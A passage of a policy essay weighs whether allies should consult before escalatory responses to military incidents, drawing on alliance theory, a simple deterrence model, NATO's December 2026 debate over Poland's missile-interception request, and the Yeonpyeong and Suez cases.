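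They would also have to decide whether the rules still made sense. Settings that were tolerable on a quiet patrol might be reckless after an ultimatum, when frightened crews on both sides are manoeuvring at speed. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, argues in *Sense, Make Sense, Act* that modern warfare is too fast for burdensome political approval during an engagement, and that governments should adapt their rules beforehand. That is right when a missile is in flight, but rearming the boats is a slower decision. A should not make it alone, because B may have supplied the faulty radar position and the boats will need C's port in the morning.

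## Whether a duty to consult weakens deterrence

Critics of a duty to consult have a good case that it weakens deterrence when a response must be both fast and escalatory. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by convincing it that an attack would fail or do it more harm than good, and critics think that threat is less believable if allies must talk first. For example, if ministers in three capitals spend 45 minutes debating whether to bomb a shore battery, the coastal state may conclude that they never will. Much of the rest of the critics' argument is about needing allies' agreement, which a duty to consult does not require.

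### Entrapment and abandonment

In alliance theory, allies fear both entrapment and abandonment. Entrapment means being drawn into a war over an ally's interests that a country does not share, or shares only in part. Abandonment means being left without expected support. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (World Politics, 1983–84) explains why governments struggle to escape both. Firm support for an ally makes it less likely to leave, but more likely to take risks that its partners will have to share. Holding back has the opposite effect. Snyder adds that this choice interacts with the choice of whether to be firm or conciliatory towards the adversary.

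In the strait, Ally C fears entrapment because A's boat may provoke a missile attack on C's port. Ally B, whose frigate is within missile range, fears that its allies will still be consulting when it is attacked. A duty to consult reassures C, which can object before A bombs a target, but it may worry B, which knows that C will use the consultation to argue against helping.

One country can have both fears at once. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) study South Korea's behaviour in three crises between the United States and North Korea. They argue that a weaker ally in this position tries to manage the conflict by coordinating with its protector while promoting peaceful alternatives. A right to be consulted would help with both fears, because the ally could argue for restraint without distancing itself from the alliance.

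It is unclear how often entrapment happens. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States fought for an ally that an American commitment had emboldened to take risks. Washington has tried to limit that danger by attaching conditions to its alliances, and states in conditional alliances have generally been less likely to start conflicts. A duty to consult could work as a mild condition if an ally that struck without consulting could expect less help afterwards.

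RAND's test is narrow, however. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025) notes that some academics think Israel dragged the United States into war by striking Iran in June 2025. That case would meet RAND's test only if Israel struck because it counted on American support, which outsiders can hardly establish. RAND's finding also concerns a superpower that can usually refuse its allies. Ally C has less choice once the coastal state has named its port as a target.

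### The case against the duty

Critics argue that deterrence needs a prompt and certain response, and that consultation delays the response and exposes divisions between allies. They expect adversaries to probe for both weaknesses.

Speed matters most when a response is meant to stop an attack in progress, because a missile must be intercepted before it hits its target. Punishment can wait longer, because an attacker who is sure of losing an airfield gains little if the loss comes a day later. But delay can also make punishment less certain, as public anger fades and other governments start to mediate.

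The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes a hypothetical case in which delay would do serious harm. Unmarked Russian troops and proxies quickly seize a symbolically important border area, then fortify it while NATO members decide whether to invoke Article 5. Allies would then have to retake ground that they might have held. The delay in this case comes from NATO's need for consensus. After an incident involving an autonomous weapon, there is often no ground to lose, though the coastal state could use the delay to move more missiles into range.

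Several writers expect Russia to exploit divisions among allies. Dickinson (2026), in *Putin cannot defeat NATO but he could divide and discredit the alliance*, argues that this would be Moscow's aim if it attacked a member. CFR's *Defending Europe If Russia Steps Out of the Gray Zone* considers limited attacks made in the hope that a weak response would fatally damage the alliance. CEPA's *Test Found Wanting* interprets Russian intrusions into Romania and Estonia as systematic taunting. None of this proves what Russian leaders intended, and some intrusions may have been accidents. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that Moscow notices feeble responses, which is hard to doubt.

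*Europe needs a new strategy for Russian grey zone aggression* (Beznosiuk and Dixon, 2026) argues that focusing on coordinating responses after attacks does not deter them. This is a fair criticism of allies who start consulting only after an attack, and it is also a reason to consult earlier and agree on likely responses in advance.

### The case for the duty

Consultation may make a response less likely but more costly to the attacker, and less likely to hit a state that did nothing. A simple calculation shows how these effects can offset one another. Let *G* be what an adversary hopes to gain from an attack and *K* what the allies' response would cost it. Let *p* be the chance of that response if it attacks, and *r* the chance that it suffers the same response without having attacked, because the allies have mistaken an accident for an attack. The adversary does better by holding back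 if

(*p* − *r*)*K* > *G*

The chance of a mistake matters because a state that expects to be bombed even if it doesn't attack has less to lose by attacking. The figures below, including the gain of 40 from an attack, are invented.

| What the allies do | Chance of response after an attack | Chance of response without one | Cost to the adversary | (*p* − *r*)*K* | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
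| Ally A responds alone and at once | 90% | 20% | 50 | 35 | No |
| The allies consult and usually respond together | 70% | 5% | 80 | 52 | Yes |
| The allies consult and usually fail to agree | 40% | 5% | 80 | 28 | No |

With these figures, consultation deters better than A's quick response if the allies respond to more than about 49 percent of real attacks, and it deters fully above 55 percent. Critics could reply that allies who disagree as much as NATO's do will often fall below that. They could also doubt that a joint response would hurt the adversary so much more than A's alone, since A may supply nearly all the bombers. But allies can add sanctions and the use of their bases, and an adversary has less hope of persuading one member of a united group to drop out.

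Consultation may also keep allies committed once fighting starts. Drawing on Snyder, Rubin argues in the Central European Journal of International and Security Studies that a state may break its promise to defend an ally if it reasonably believes that the ally is very likely to entrap it soon and it cannot reduce that likelihood. A duty to consult gives Ally C a chance to reduce the likelihood that A will entrap it. If A has listened to C and changed its plan, C will find it harder to justify staying out.

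### Poland's request, December 2026

These arguments came up when NATO foreign ministers met in Brussels on 2 December 2026, twelve days after Russian missiles fell in Poland. Poland asked its allies to consider shooting down missiles and drones over Ukraine, before they reached NATO territory. Polish foreign minister Radek Sikorski said the alliance should "anticipate how to neutralize threats, not just wait for them", according to AsiaOne's *Rubio warns against widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns* (2026), an Associated Press report. He called this a Ukrainian proposal and wanted allies to study whether it was practical before deciding.

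After the meeting, reporters repeatedly asked Mark Rutte whether Poland should be able to shoot down Russian weapons without consulting its allies. "At the moment, there is no consensus on that," he said. Inquisitr's *Rubio warns of growing risk Ukraine war will spread* (2026) reports a broader statement from before the meeting, that there was no consensus on shooting them down over Ukraine at all. The two statements differ because an ally could support interception over Ukraine and still expect Poland to consult its allies first.

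Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, warned that the danger of the war spreading had grown alarmingly. He feared an incident with casualties that "creates an internal dynamic in one of these countries" and pulls it into the fighting. This is close to Snyder's idea of entrapment. But he did not oppose the Polish request. He said he would shoot down a missile fired at his country if he could, and that doing so over Ukraine would need coordination with Kyiv but should not be controversial.

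Finland was open to the idea and promised to scrutinise it. Canada said it took the proposal very seriously. Germany was reluctant to encourage action outside allied territory, and its foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, said allies defend every inch of that territory, "not more and not less". Jutarnji list's *Propala šansa da NATO postigne prijelomni dogovor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, says the allies were so divided that an attempt at a joint statement failed.

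The meeting supports the critics' point about exposure, since Russia could learn from press reports which governments would hesitate. It is weaker evidence that consultation caused the delay. Katola (2026), in *After Russian missiles crash in Poland, Rubio backs Warsaw’s right*, reports Rutte saying that allies had debated the idea for years. Haase and Blank (2026), in *Russische Raketen*, also raise the practical question of whether the allies have enough weapons and ammunition.

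The public split also cannot explain the November missiles, which fell before the meeting, although earlier splits might have encouraged Russia. The disagreement was exposed in large part because ministers argued at a meeting with the press outside. Three governments could disagree just as strongly on a secure line without the coastal state finding out.

### Acting without consensus

Two days later, the Atlantic Council's *NATO shouldn’t wait for consensus to counter Russian attacks* (2026) drew the opposite lesson from the meeting, that allies should defend themselves without waiting for agreement. EconoTimes' *NATO Should Not Wait for Consensus to Counter Russian Attacks* (2026) summarises the piece, in which Torie Taussig argues that Russia will step up its attacks unless it faces harsher consequences, and that NATO should therefore support responses by single countries and voluntary coalitions.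 Examples of Russian attacks include drone attacks on merchant ships off Romania and Bulgaria that killed more than 30 civilians within a few weeks.

Countries were already acting this way. Estonia closed its land border crossings with Russia on 1 December. Poland's defence minister said Poland would immediately help a neighbouring ally under attack, without waiting for NATO's approval, but did not make clear how.

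Taussig criticizes the need for consensus. If allies only had to consult, Poland could hear Germany's objections and then go ahead with its own forces. In the commentary, Taussig even proposes that NATO informally keep track of national measures, which would be difficult unless governments told one another what they were doing.

But tracking informs Germany without giving it a chance to be heard, and Germany would share the risk if Russia retaliated against a coalition that Germany had not joined. A government that learns of a strike from a list may also be slower to help with the consequences. Poland's promise could conflict with a duty to consult if the immediate help included strikes on Russian territory, but not if Polish jets only shot down drones over Lithuania.

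Some critics want adversaries to be less sure of what the West will do next. CEPA's *NATO Should Just Shoot Down Russia's Missiles*, an earlier call for interception over western Ukraine, makes this argument about Moscow. Such uncertainty may be useful against a government planning an attack, but it is risky after an autonomous incident. The coastal state already cannot tell whether the first shot was deliberate or a malfunction, and a surprising second move would make it seem more likely to have been deliberate.

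### Yeonpyeong and Suez

On 23 November 2010 North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. South Korean guns fired back within about a quarter of an hour, and Seoul then considered a larger retaliation. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary at the time, recalls in his memoir *Duty* (2014) that Washington thought the original plans, which involved aircraft as well as artillery, "disproportionately aggressive". President Barack Obama and senior officials telephoned their South Korean counterparts over several days, and South Korea did not carry out the air strikes.

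The restraint drew complaints that the response had been weak. South Korea's defence minister resigned within days, and the government loosened its rules for returning fire. But the restraint did not obviously weaken deterrence. On 20 December South Korea held a live-fire drill on the island, and North Korea, which had threatened to retaliate, did not. In 2013 the two allies signed a joint plan for responding to North Korean provocations, so they had agreed on more of their response before the next one.

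South Korea's response at Yeonpyeong shows that an ally can return fire immediately and still consult before widening a conflict. The case doesn't establish that the calls prevented a war, because Seoul might have held back anyway and Gates mentions signs that China was urging restraint on the North. The United States also had unusual influence over South Korea, which depended on its forces, so Ally C could call Ally A just as often and achieve much less.

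During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France hid their plan to attack Egypt from their ally, the United States. After Egypt nationalised the canal company on 26 July, the two governments discussed the dispute with Washington for weeks, and President Dwight Eisenhower made clear that he opposed using force. In October they secretly agreed with Israel that it would attack Egypt and give them a pretext to intervene. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French aircraft began bombing two days later.

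The United States supported calls for a ceasefire at the United Nations and withheld financial help while the pound was under pressure. The Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France. Britain stopped fighting on 6 November, with its forces holding only part of the canal, and France had to follow. Both had withdrawn by Christmas.

Britain and France had three months to consult the United States before the 1956 Suez operation, but they kept their plans secret because they expected a refusal. Suez is therefore weak evidence about decisions made in minutes. It does show how quickly a military operation can collapse when it depends on an ally that nobody consulted. Consultation might not have produced a stronger joint response, since Eisenhower would probably still have refused, but Britain and France would have learned the consequences of going ahead before their troops landed.

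### Leaving interception free

If the duty covers only escalatory responses, most of the argument about speed no longer applies, because allies can intercept incoming missiles without consulting, so an attacker gains nothing from the ministers' discussion. Critics are still right that consultation could let a mobile launcher escape, which would weaken deterrence a little. The argument about division also still applies, but allies who disagree about bombing a coast would disagree even without a duty to consult.

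The Polish request is harder because it concerns interception that could widen a war. A missile bound for Poland is an incoming weapon wherever it is shot down. But over Ukraine, allied forces would be firing in a country at war, at missiles that might never have entered Poland. If a missile was heading for Lviv, in western Ukraine, they would have joined Ukraine's air defence by shooting it down.

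A Kh-101 cruise missile can change course and flies at roughly 700 kilometres an hour, so the one that crashed 60 kilometres inside Poland in November would have covered that distance in about five minutes. Engaging it 60 kilometres earlier would give a crew about five more minutes, which is enough to help the crew but far too short for a call between ministers. A rule requiring consultation before each shot would therefore amount to a ban on firing.

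Allies could instead consult once about the policy. A standing order to fire on any Russian missile within, say, 60 kilometres of the border would bring down many aimed at Ukraine. The duty to consult should cover such an order because it would extend the area in which allied forces fight, even though each shot is an interception. Germany could argue for a narrower zone or for firing only at missiles heading for Poland. Ukraine would have to consent because the zone would be in its airspace. Poland could then adopt the policy even if Germany objected, and let its crews decide on individual shots.

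This would take days of discussion before the policy began but add no delay afterwards. Poland has roughly done this by raising the idea before acting on it. The discussion would also need to cover the batteries' settings. Both Ukrainian and Russian aircraft, drones and air defence missiles use that airspace, and a battery in automatic mode could shoot down a Ukrainian jet, as a Patriot crew once shot down a British one.
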